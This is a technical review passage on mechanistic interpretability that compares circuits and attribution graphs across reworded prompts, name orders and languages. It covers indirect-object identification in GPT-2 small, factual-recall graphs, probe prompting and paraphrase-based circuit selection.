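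The published circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so it should fail if both names are repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three sets of 200 prompts. The standard set used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The DoubleIO set added a sentence like "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and the TripleIO set added a second, "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on each set.

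| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Circuit with extra edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | not needed |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The model did worse when "Mary" was repeated as well as "John", but the circuit kept nearly all of its preference for the right name. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. Wang and colleagues found the circuit using prompts that repeat only "John", so it has paths to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from a second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads then get a clear signal against "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary".

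They call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, "John". It is visible in head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8), one of the S-inhibition heads. In the full model, this head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" in both the model and the circuit, which may be why the full model still tends to prefer "Mary".

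Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts to find out what the full model does on them. The heads with the largest effects were the same as before, and no new head mattered enough to add to the circuit. Nainani and colleagues also restored some of the input edges that the published circuit leaves out. On DoubleIO prompts, ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77 per cent of the model's logit difference. On TripleIO prompts, twenty edges from the second and third "Mary" brought it to 79 per cent.

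The circuits for all three sets therefore have the same 26 heads. The published circuit has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130. Each circuit contains the one before it, so the Jaccard similarity with the published circuit is 0.92 for DoubleIO and 0.85 for TripleIO. The evidence is stronger for shared heads than for shared edges, because the search scored all the heads in the model afresh, while the edge count started from the published circuit and only added edges, so the overlap was bound to be high.

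These scores did not predict how well the model would perform. Its logit difference fell by 39 per cent on DoubleIO prompts and 65 per cent on TripleIO prompts, even though node overlap was complete, with every published component still in use. The added edges lowered the logit difference because they carry the same kind of signal as the old ones, that a name is repeated, but about the correct answer. The overlap therefore helps explain the decline, since a mechanism that suppresses repeated names will partly suppress "Mary" when that name is repeated.

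Nainani and colleagues also found that both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John" in the opening clause. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, mostly attends to whichever name comes first. They suggested that this helps determine which of the two repeated names the model suppresses, but left the details to later work.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average over 200 prompts can hide some that the circuit handles badly. To find such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's full output distribution with the model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

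D = Σ M(t) × ln(M(t) / C(t)),

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. If the model is almost certain of one name, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of less than 1 per cent.

One test paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. Activations from the corrupted prompt replaced those in the ablated parts of the model. The mean divergence was 5.15, and 1 per cent of the pairs exceeded 9.25. The worst pair, at 14.64, had an ordinary-looking IOI prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt.

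Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active in romantic contexts. But the other four pairs involved a basketball, and some other combinations of object and place also did badly, so romance is at best part of the explanation.

The choice of corrupted prompts made a larger difference. When the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the original, as in earlier work, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 and the 99th percentile to 2.49. Some failures remained, with a reported maximum of 8.83, although the worst pair listed scores 7.07. In that pair, Stephen and Jacob are together and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model predicted "Stephen" but the circuit predicted "Jacob". In all ten of the worst pairs listed for this condition, the circuit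 predicted the giver instead of the recipient.

The argument for mixing the prompts freely is that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should not affect the circuit. It did, which suggests the explanation leaves something out. But mixing activations from two unrelated scenes may also disrupt later parts of the model in ways that no ordinary prompt would. Together, the two conditions support the narrower conclusion that the circuit matches the model well on typical matched pairs and poorly on a small minority.

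uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts one needs to put a limit on such failures. Suppose one tests n prompts, drawn independently, and wants an upper bound on the true 95th percentile of the divergence. The bound is the divergence that ranks at the 96th percentile of the sample, where the extra point is a safety margin. It fails only if at least 96 per cent of the sample comes from the lowest 95 per cent of the distribution, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that. With 1,282 prompts, the bound holds with 95 per cent probability. The guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way, so it does not carry over to a new template.

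A large divergence could mean that the model used a different mechanism on the prompts with a kiss, or that the published circuit lacks a part that the model always uses but that only matters on some prompts. To tell which, one has to trace the circuit for each kind of prompt separately.

### Different features for the two name orders

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a small comparison of this kind by tracing GPT-2 small on two prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. One began "When Mary and John" (ABBA) and the other "When John and Mary" (BABA), and in both John then gave something away.

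Ge and colleagues used transcoders for the MLP blocks and sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and the outputs of the attention layers. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild an activation from a small number of features. They first traced the features with the attention patterns fixed, as in an attribution graph. For the attention heads that mattered, they then traced which pairs of features made those heads attend where they did, which an attribution graph does not show.

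The two circuits agreed with each other and with the published one at the level of heads, but their features differed. On the BABA prompt, "Mary" comes just after "and", so it activates a feature for the second item in a pair of the form "A and B". The second "John" activates an induction feature, which carries the information that "and" followed "John" earlier. At the end of the prompt, "to" activates a feature that matches the item after "and", so the name-mover heads attend to "Mary".

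This route does not work on the ABBA prompt, where the name after "and" is "John". There the first "Mary" activates a feature that marks a likely main topic of the text, and the features at the final token select that topic instead. Unlike the BABA features, which identify the answer by its place after "and", this topic feature depends on the name's apparent importance and contains no information about the "and" that follows the name.

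In Ge and colleagues' list, the features for "John", "and" and "Mary", the feature for words that usually precede a name or object, and the feature for the word after "John" play the same role in both circuits, although they describe the circuits as composed of completely different features. They also call their account non-rigorous and warn that it may not generalise beyond these inputs. One prompt for each name order is too few to establish whether the difference comes from name order in general or from these particular names.

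### Tracing the signals that direct attention

Franco and colleagues made the comparison on thousands of prompts using ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). The method needs only one run of the original model per prompt and no trained features or corrupted prompt. For each head in the circuit, it identifies the signals that made the head attend to a particular token.

Before normalisation, the score that a head gives to source token s when reading from destination token d is

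score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens. Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which the head's weights determine, so it is the same for every prompt. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts,

Ω = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Each part k pairs a direction u_k at the destination with a direction v_k at the source, and σ_k is its strength. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. A pair contributes strongly to attention when the destination token's vector has a large component along u_k and the source token's vector has a large component along v_k.

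The tracing then works as follows.

1. Choose a head and the two tokens it connects, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Kelly" in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".
2. Split the vector at "to" into the separate outputs of all earlier heads, MLP blocks and the token embedding.
3. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the candidates' contributions add up to the head's exact scores.
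4. Rank the candidates by how much each raises the attention on "Kelly".
5. Remove them from the top of the ranking, one at a time, and recalculate the attention after each removal. Stop when the attention on "Kelly" falls below a threshold.
6. Keep the removed candidates as the signals that caused the head to attend there. Do the same at the source with the directions v_k, then repeat the whole procedure for the heads that wrote the signals.

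The tracing starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer and continues until no attention remains to be explained. It produces a graph for that prompt, with model components as nodes and signals as edges.

The ranking in step 4 has to take account of competition between tokens, because attention weights always add up to 1. A signal that raises the scores of all tokens equally has no effect. If C_ij is the contribution of candidate i to the score on token j, its rank depends on

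∫₀¹ p_s(t) × (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt,

where p_j(t) is the attention on token j after multiplying all the scores by t. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to the chosen token with its average contribution to all the tokens, weighted by attention. This is the method of integrated gradients applied to a single attention weight.

For IOI the threshold was 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. This is two and a half times an even share of attention, or about 0.16 with 16 tokens. Franco and colleagues chose the multiplier from the distribution of attention weights, and lower multipliers give larger graphs. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the previous version of the method.

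ACC++ covers a different part of the computation from an attribution graph. It shows why a head attended to a token, but it does not trace what caused an MLP block to write an important signal. Two ACC++ graphs could therefore match even if the MLP blocks produced the same signals in different ways.

### How the circuits group

Franco and colleagues worded the IOI task in 15 ways, each in both name orders, and generated 100 prompts for every combination, or 3,000 in total. Some wordings changed only the opening, for example from "Then" to "Afterwards". Others changed the scene, so that the two people had a long argument and one then said something to the other. The researchers traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, keeping only the prompts that each model answered correctly.

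To compare two circuits, they listed each circuit's edges with the singular direction that each edge used, and took 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the two lists as the distance. They then grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering, which starts with each circuit on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. They did not use the template labels in the grouping. The lists also left out token positions, so two circuits with the same edges and directions would match even if a name appeared at a different position.

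The pattern was different in each model:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups by wording.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a consistent split by name order.
- In Gemma-2-2B, there was some tendency to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups cut across both kinds of template.

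Clustering software will produce groups from almost any data, so the first two results are informative because their groups align with the templates. The 100 prompts in each combination varied in their names, and in place and object where the wording included them. In GPT-2 small, those changes and the changes in wording mattered less than name order. Prompt length also affects the threshold, so differences in length could help separate wordings. But lengths varied for GPT-2 small too, and its circuits did not group by wording, so length alone probably does not explain the Pythia result.

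A tester can't tell from the text alone which changes to a prompt are minor. In GPT-2 small, swapping the names substantially changes the set of signals, but rewording the sentence does not. The pattern in Pythia-160M is closer to the reverse, so finding that one model's circuits are stable under rewording doesn't show that another model's are.

The level of detail in the comparison also affects the result. Franco and colleagues repeated the clustering with three kinds of list. For GPT-2 small, the node list covered 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, the edge list covered 10,296 possible edges into attention heads, and the signal list divided each edge by singular direction, giving 658,944 possible entries. The templates became easier to separate at each step from nodes to edges to signals.

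A more detailed comparison can also pick up minor differences. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt in which two people were working at a store with one in which they were "commuting to the station". The two wordings fell into separate groups, but their circuits were highly similar. Most of the same heads sent matching signals, with only the names and objects changed, so few people would say that the model had found the recipient by a new method. One difference was that "commuting to" adds another "to", and head 4.5 did extra work to mark the later "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

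### Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small

To examine the split by name order in GPT-2 small more closely, Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. For each head, they added up the incoming signals in each of the two circuits and measured the cosine similarity between the totals.

Head 9.9 is a name-mover head in both circuits, but the signals it read at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity across the two name orders. The signals at the names it attended to had a similarity near zero. A node comparison would still count this head as shared because it appears in both circuits.

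The representative BABA prompt is the one about Jack and Kelly. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output. The label comes from texts in which the signal is strong, many of them computer code or scientific writing where a "2" follows a "1" or a "y" follows an "x".

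The ABBA representative is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The right answer, "Justin", comes first in the pair, so the "second item" signal would point to the wrong name. Head 9.9 relies instead on signals with vaguer labels, such as tokens that complete a structure or repeat an earlier element. In both circuits, head 9.9 also uses a signal from five MLP blocks that marks the right answer as a proper noun.

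Head 5.9 reads almost the same signals in both circuits, so its node match is sound. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit reads signals much like those that head 4.7 reads in the ABBA circuit. These two heads may be doing the same job, but a node comparison counts them as different parts. Node overlap can therefore overstate the similarity between two circuits at one head and understate it at another.

This account of head 9.9 has two weaknesses. The representative prompts differ in wording and names as well as in name order. Wording did not divide the circuits in GPT-2 small, so it probably isn't the main cause, but two prompts that differed only in name order would make a better comparison. The labels are also uncertain. In an automatic test, a second language model tried to use each signal's label to distinguish texts that strongly activate the signal from random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63 per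 cent of the signals met the researchers' statistical criterion, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

The earlier feature study by Ge and colleagues provides some independent support, because its features came from trained autoencoders, whereas the ACC++ signals came from the head's own weights. Ge and colleagues found a feature for the item after "and" on their BABA prompt, but no route through such a feature on their ABBA prompt. In both studies, GPT-2 small identifies the right name as the second of a pair when it comes second, and by some less specific property when it comes first.

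### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also compared circuits across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model, using four wordings per language and both name orders. The circuits in all four languages shared most of their heads and MLP blocks.

The signals were less uniform. The mGPT circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping the most. The circuit for a French ABBA prompt was thus closer to the one for an English ABBA prompt than to the one for a French BABA prompt. In Gemma-2-2B the circuits grouped by language but not by name order, which fits the model's weak response to name order in English.

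The average distance between circuits also correlated with the distance between languages. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genetic distance, which reflects descent from common ancestors. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

However, four languages make only six pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because each language belongs to three of them, and even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 would run from about 0.06 to 0.98. Three of the four languages also descend from Latin, so a gap between English and the rest could produce most of the correlation. Related languages share vocabulary as well as grammar, so some of the signals may match because the words do. For example, the Spanish and Portuguese prompts both contain "restaurante". The result is compatible with a shared mechanism that receives language-specific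 inputs, but six pairs can't establish a general relation between circuit distance and linguistic distance.

### What the clusters show without an intervention

The clusters show that the signals behind attention vary systematically with the template. Whether that amounts to different mechanisms depends partly on how one describes the task. Suppose the model always follows the rule "find which of the two names is repeated, and copy the other". It would need some internal record of whether the repeated name came first or second, and that record would differ between ABBA and BABA prompts. The signals would then cluster by name order even though the model followed a single rule.

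Franco and colleagues favour a stronger reading, in which GPT-2 small uses different upstream mechanisms to feed head 9.9 for the two orders. A lack of symmetry between the orders supports this reading. If they differed only in a record of position, we would expect the "second item" signal on BABA prompts to have a matching "first item" signal on ABBA prompts, but neither Franco and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues describe one. However, this argument depends on the labels given to individual signals, which are the least certain part of the evidence.

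The interventions built into ACC++ remove a signal and recalculate the attention of a single head, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. A signal can pass this test but have little effect on the final answer, perhaps because another head compensates. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed or strengthened sets of signals in the running model. This changed performance on IOI substantially, while doing the same with random signals had much weaker effects. The experiment shows that the signals affect the answer, but not that the signals that distinguish the two clusters matter more than those the clusters share.

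The obvious next step is to insert the signals that enter head 9.9 on a BABA prompt into the run on its ABBA twin. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's preference by swapping the position signal in the S-inhibition heads, which suggests that this insertion would make head 9.9 attend to the wrong name. That result would confirm that the difference has an effect, but it would fit either reading, because a position record with the wrong value and a signal to attend to the second item in a pair would both misdirect the head.

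Removing the four heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item would be more informative if done on matched prompts in both orders. If performance collapsed on BABA but not on ABBA, the two orders would depend on different parts of the model, and testers could infer little about faults in one from success on the other. If performance fell equally on both, testers would have better grounds for treating the two orders as one case. The clusters alone can't show which is true, and because they include only prompts the model answered correctly, they also can't show whether either route is more likely to fail.

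## Factual recall and other attribution graphs across phrasings

An IOI prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to choose a name and copy it. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't mention Austin, so the model must recall the name from its training. Rewording a factual prompt can more easily change which parts of the model produce the answer, because several parts may each hold information that favours it.

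### Several sources for one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how language models recall one-step facts, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Earlier researchers had found that the first MLP blocks collect known facts about a subject at its last token, before the model has read which fact the prompt asks for. Chughtai et al. investigated how later parts of the model use those facts.

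 To answer it, they used direct logit attribution, which measures how much one component adds directly to the score of a given word. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution to the logit of word w, ignoring normalisation, is

Σ_s a_s × (u_w · O x_s).

Here a_s is the attention from the final token to token s, x_s is the residual-stream vector at s, O is the head's fixed transformation, and u_w is the output direction for w. Each term belongs to one token, so one can divide a head's support for "Italy" into a part from "Colosseum" and a part from "country of".

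Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their support for the answer from the subject as from the relation. They output facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
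- Mixed heads draw on both places and favour the right answer more than the alternatives.
- MLP blocks at the final token promote many answers of the requested type, much as relation heads do.

The right answer wins because it is the one that all these contributions support. A two-step question such as the Dallas one was outside their study, but the same arithmetic can illustrate it, with invented scores:

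| Source | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that respond to Texas | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Parts that respond to "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a new wording weakens the Texas parts to 1 and strengthens the "capital" parts to 3. Austin still scores 4, but Sacramento now scores 3, so the lead has halved. Both wordings use the same sources and give the same answer, but the edge weights differ, and pruning might remove the Texas parts from the new graph altogether. Comparing the graphs would therefore show a change that isn't visible in the answers.

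The additive account is limited evidence about rewording. Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten set of facts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Direct logit attribution also misses effects that pass through later components. They found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the heads' roles may be less distinct there.

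In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph has a path from "Dallas" to Texas features and then to features that promote "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step path therefore causally affects the answer, but because the shortcut also leads to "Austin", rewording the prompt could change how much each path contributes.

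### The probe-prompting study

A feature's role is often unclear from one prompt. In a graph for the Dallas question, one feature is active on the final "is", where it could be detecting that word or preparing some output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, resolve such cases by checking where the feature activates in short related texts. Across five of these texts, the feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so they label it "say capital".

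*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a study listed by ICML, uses Gemma-2-2B. Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a single word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relation, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the rules place 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "say Austin".

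To test stability, Birardi and Paulo wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer for each of 97 entities. The entities come from four domains: US state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the feature sets, then the percentages of shared features that kept their supernode, moved to a fitting new one, or moved to an unrelated one.

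| Domain | Overlap | Early layers | Late layers | Kept | Fitting change | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5 | 12.8 | 39.7 |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0 | 9.9 | 19.1 |

Every overall overlap exceeded the level in 2,000 random permutations (p < 0.001). But the overlap figures seem to compare different entities, not different wordings for one entity. Birardi and Paulo report 1,225 pairs for US states, which is the number of pairs among 50 entities. The other counts, 210, 91 and 66, match the numbers of pairs among 21, 14 and 12 entities, for a total of 97 entities across the four groups. An overlap of 0.465 therefore probably means that questions about Dallas and Oakland share nearly half their features.

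The activation results bear more directly on rewording. Features had a stability score above 0.90 across prompt variants in every domain. They peaked on the same token in 85 to 98 per cent of comparisons, and on the same type of token (function word or content word) in 93 to 99 per cent. These figures measure how consistently a feature responds, but a feature that responds consistently can still contribute to the answer under only some wordings. The grouping procedure also discards features whose role or name is unstable across the probe texts. If that filtering came before the activation measurements, it would raise the figures.

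The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 119 features that keep the same supernode, and these carry about half of the influence in each graph. Another 29 features appear in both graphs but change supernode. According to Birardi and Paulo's list, 25 of those changes suit the new question, including 15 features that move from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". If those 15 were labelled by their role, promoting a state capital, their label would not change. This pair is more alike than about 93 per cent of the US pairs.

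Role changes are hardest to interpret for books, where nearly 40 per cent of the shared features moved to an unrelated supernode. Birardi and Paulo think their keyword matching handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly. If so, much of the apparent instability comes from the labels, not the model.

### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo used entity swaps to test whether corresponding features, such as those for Texas and California, play the same causal role. They suppressed features for the entity in the prompt and amplified the corresponding features from another entity's graph, leaving attention free to change. They counted a swap as successful if the text the model then generated contained the second entity's answer.

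They compared the labelled features with two controls. One was a set of random features matched for number and layer, and the other was the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Domain | Labelled, default setting | Labelled, best setting | Random, best setting | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
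| Books | 6.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 4.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

For each pair, the "best setting" for labelled features is the best of seven combinations of concepts, each tried at a range of amplification strengths. The rate of 72.8 per cent is therefore the share of pairs for which at least one setting worked. The random control had fewer attempts because it used only three feature sets, with the same search over strengths, but this can hardly explain a gap of 72 points.

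Amplifying "say Austin" features might produce "Austin" regardless of what the rest of the model computes. Swapping the intermediate concept is more informative, because the model still has to compute the answer from it. Changing only the state features succeeded for 24.1 per cent of US pairs, compared with 8.3 per cent for the city features. Changing only the book features redirected the author in 63.3 per cent of pairs. In those cases, later parts of the model processed the inserted concept much as they would have processed the original.

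Removing the old answer was easy. At the default setting, random features removed it in 83.4 per cent of US swaps, compared with 92.8 per cent for labelled features, and for books random features removed it more often than labelled ones. If ablating the same features removes the answer under two different wordings, that is therefore little evidence of a shared mechanism, and producing a specific new answer is a much stricter test.

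Another experiment used Dallas as the target for the other 49 states. The automatic supernodes changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 states, and human-labelled supernodes did so for 38. The human-labelled interventions amplified 4 features at a time on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic ones. Shuffling the human labels reduced the successes to zero. Feature lists of very different sizes can therefore have the same causal role, which a Jaccard score between them would obscure.

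All the swaps within a domain use the same sentence template. They support the idea that corresponding features play corresponding roles for different entities, but they don't test whether the features keep those roles when the wording changes.

### Graphs that explain a concept

The graphs so far explain an output word. The method in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, called concept-targeted attribution, instead explains why the model represents a concept such as toxicity. It starts from a linear probe, a direction θ in activation space that separates examples of the concept from other text. The probe score for a residual-stream vector x is

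S = θ · x,

and the graph traces which features raised S on a given prompt. The concepts were toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning, where the reasoning probe separates questions that need several steps from simple recall.

One prompt can yield quite different graphs for the next token and for a probe's score. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but changed the toxicity score by only 0.7. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating features that appeared only in the probe's graph changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. Graphs from two phrasings are therefore comparable only if they explain the same target.

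The cross-prompt analysis covered 100 prompts per concept, all different texts rather than rewordings of one another. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature would. The researchers concluded that the graphs share a core but vary at the periphery.

The way they chose the core builds in part of that result. They recorded which of 100 strongly active features were present on each prompt and used ridge regression to predict the probe score from those records. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, and it shrinks those of rare features most. If the features are uncorrelated and the columns keep their original scale, it multiplies each coefficient by

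v / (v + 10), with v = 100 p(1 − p),

where p is the share of the 100 prompts on which the feature appears and 10 is the penalty that the researchers used. The multiplier is 0.71 for a feature present on half the prompts and 0.09 for a feature present on one. A ranking by coefficient size therefore favours features that recur, and comparing the winners with random features will show that they recur.

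The selection also has the opposite bias, because the regression would ignore the most universal part of any core. A feature present on every prompt has v = 0 and so cannot predict differences between prompts. Choosing features on half the prompts and counting them on the other half would guard against chance findings but leave both biases. A simpler method would avoid them by counting the features that occur in at least half, or at least 90 per cent, of the graphs, and then counting how many of those also occur in graphs for unrelated text.

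The individual features suggest that the core is less consistent across prompts than its name implies. Two features that dominate the toxicity predictions each appear on about half the prompts and respond to particular kinds of insult and expletive. Three of the main truthfulness features each appear on only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts. One sentiment feature appears on 87 but responds almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it probably marks the text as a film review. Its recurrence reflects the choice of prompts more than how the model judges sentiment.

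### The same features in other languages and other sums

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt but preserves the task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Other features depended on the language and led the model to output the right word for "large".

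Three interventions support this division. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model give a word similar to "small" in each language. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word it applies to and the output language can therefore be changed separately, which is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than overlap alone.

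The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers and much lower near the input and output. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, so testing rewordings on a small model may understate how much a larger one shares features across phrasings.

Analysis tools can hide a shared mechanism. When Birardi and Paulo ran their English grouping rules on a French version of the "small" prompt, the supernodes were incoherent because the rules did not cover French function words. Adding a short list of those words made the supernodes reliable again. Someone who compared only the first French supernodes with the English ones might have concluded that the model handled French differently.

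Addition is a similar case that involves no translation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The second path includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that never state a sum, such as a journal citation where the volume number and the journal's starting date determine the year. Intervening on the feature in such texts changed the predicted number in the direction expected if the model uses the feature to add. However, they found these texts by looking for places where the feature was active, so the examples show that the model reuses it in some unstated sums, but not how often the model adds by other means.

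### Using paraphrases to explain one prompt

Differences between the circuits for two phrasings may also come from the extraction method. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the circuit behind a model's response to a single prompt, using attention heads and MLP blocks rather than transcoder features. EAP-IG often failed to find such a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits traced from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a task-level circuit of the same size recovered about 65 per cent.

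They noticed that a circuit traced from a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the model's response to the original prompt when the original's own circuit did not. Their explanation is that the edge scores are noisy and ignore how edges act in combination. The scores separate important edges from trivial ones roughly, but small errors decide which edges make the final cut. Their remedy has four steps:

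1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt, usually nine.
2. Score every edge separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of a fixed size from each set of scores.
4. Run all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful.

The method selects one circuit rather than merging several. Merging them by averaging scores over the original prompt and its paraphrases did no better than using the original alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

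Choosing the best circuit requires a faithfulness score that works on one prompt. The usual score divides by the gap between the model's results on the normal and corrupted prompts, and it can become very large when the gap is small. Wu and Barez use

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1),

where m, G and C are as in the earlier faithfulness formula and G′ is the model run on the corrupted prompt. The score stays between 0 and 1 and penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the model. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives 2.15, while NDF gives 0.

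In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, selected circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3 per cent of the model's edges) reached an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Circuits from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same average. The rewording was fairly mild, since GPT-4o paraphrased only the stem of each question.

Picking the best of ten circuits will raise the score even if they differ only by chance, so Wu and Barez checked whether the best-scoring circuits contained more of what the model used. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias and ablated gender-related features found through the best and worst circuits. The bias fell by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. Measured in probability, the reductions were only 0.063 and 0.011, from a starting bias of 0.542, but the ordering supports using NDF to choose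 between circuits.

For one IOI prompt, they compared the task-level circuit with the circuits from the prompt and its "paraphrases", each limited to 500 edges. All of them shared 66 edges, far more than chance would produce. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the original prompt's. The "paraphrases" were other IOI prompts with different contents, so the 66 edges are evidence of a core for the task, not specifically for rewordings. Without circuits from another task, one can't tell how many of the 66 are general-purpose connections.

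### What recurs and what does not

Early-layer features overlap most when Gemma-2-2B answers similarly worded questions about different entities, but they overlap little when Claude 3.5 Haiku reads translations of the same text. The models and measurements differ, but a plausible reason is that early features respond to the specific words in a prompt. High overlap in early layers may therefore mean only that two prompts share words, and overlap in the middle layers would be better evidence of shared processing.

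Features for the operation and its subject, such as "opposite" and "small", recur when the wording changes, and the cross-language interventions support their role. Features close to the output depend more on the particular answer or language. A small set of edges recurs across per-prompt circuits, while many others vary, partly because of noise in the edge scores.

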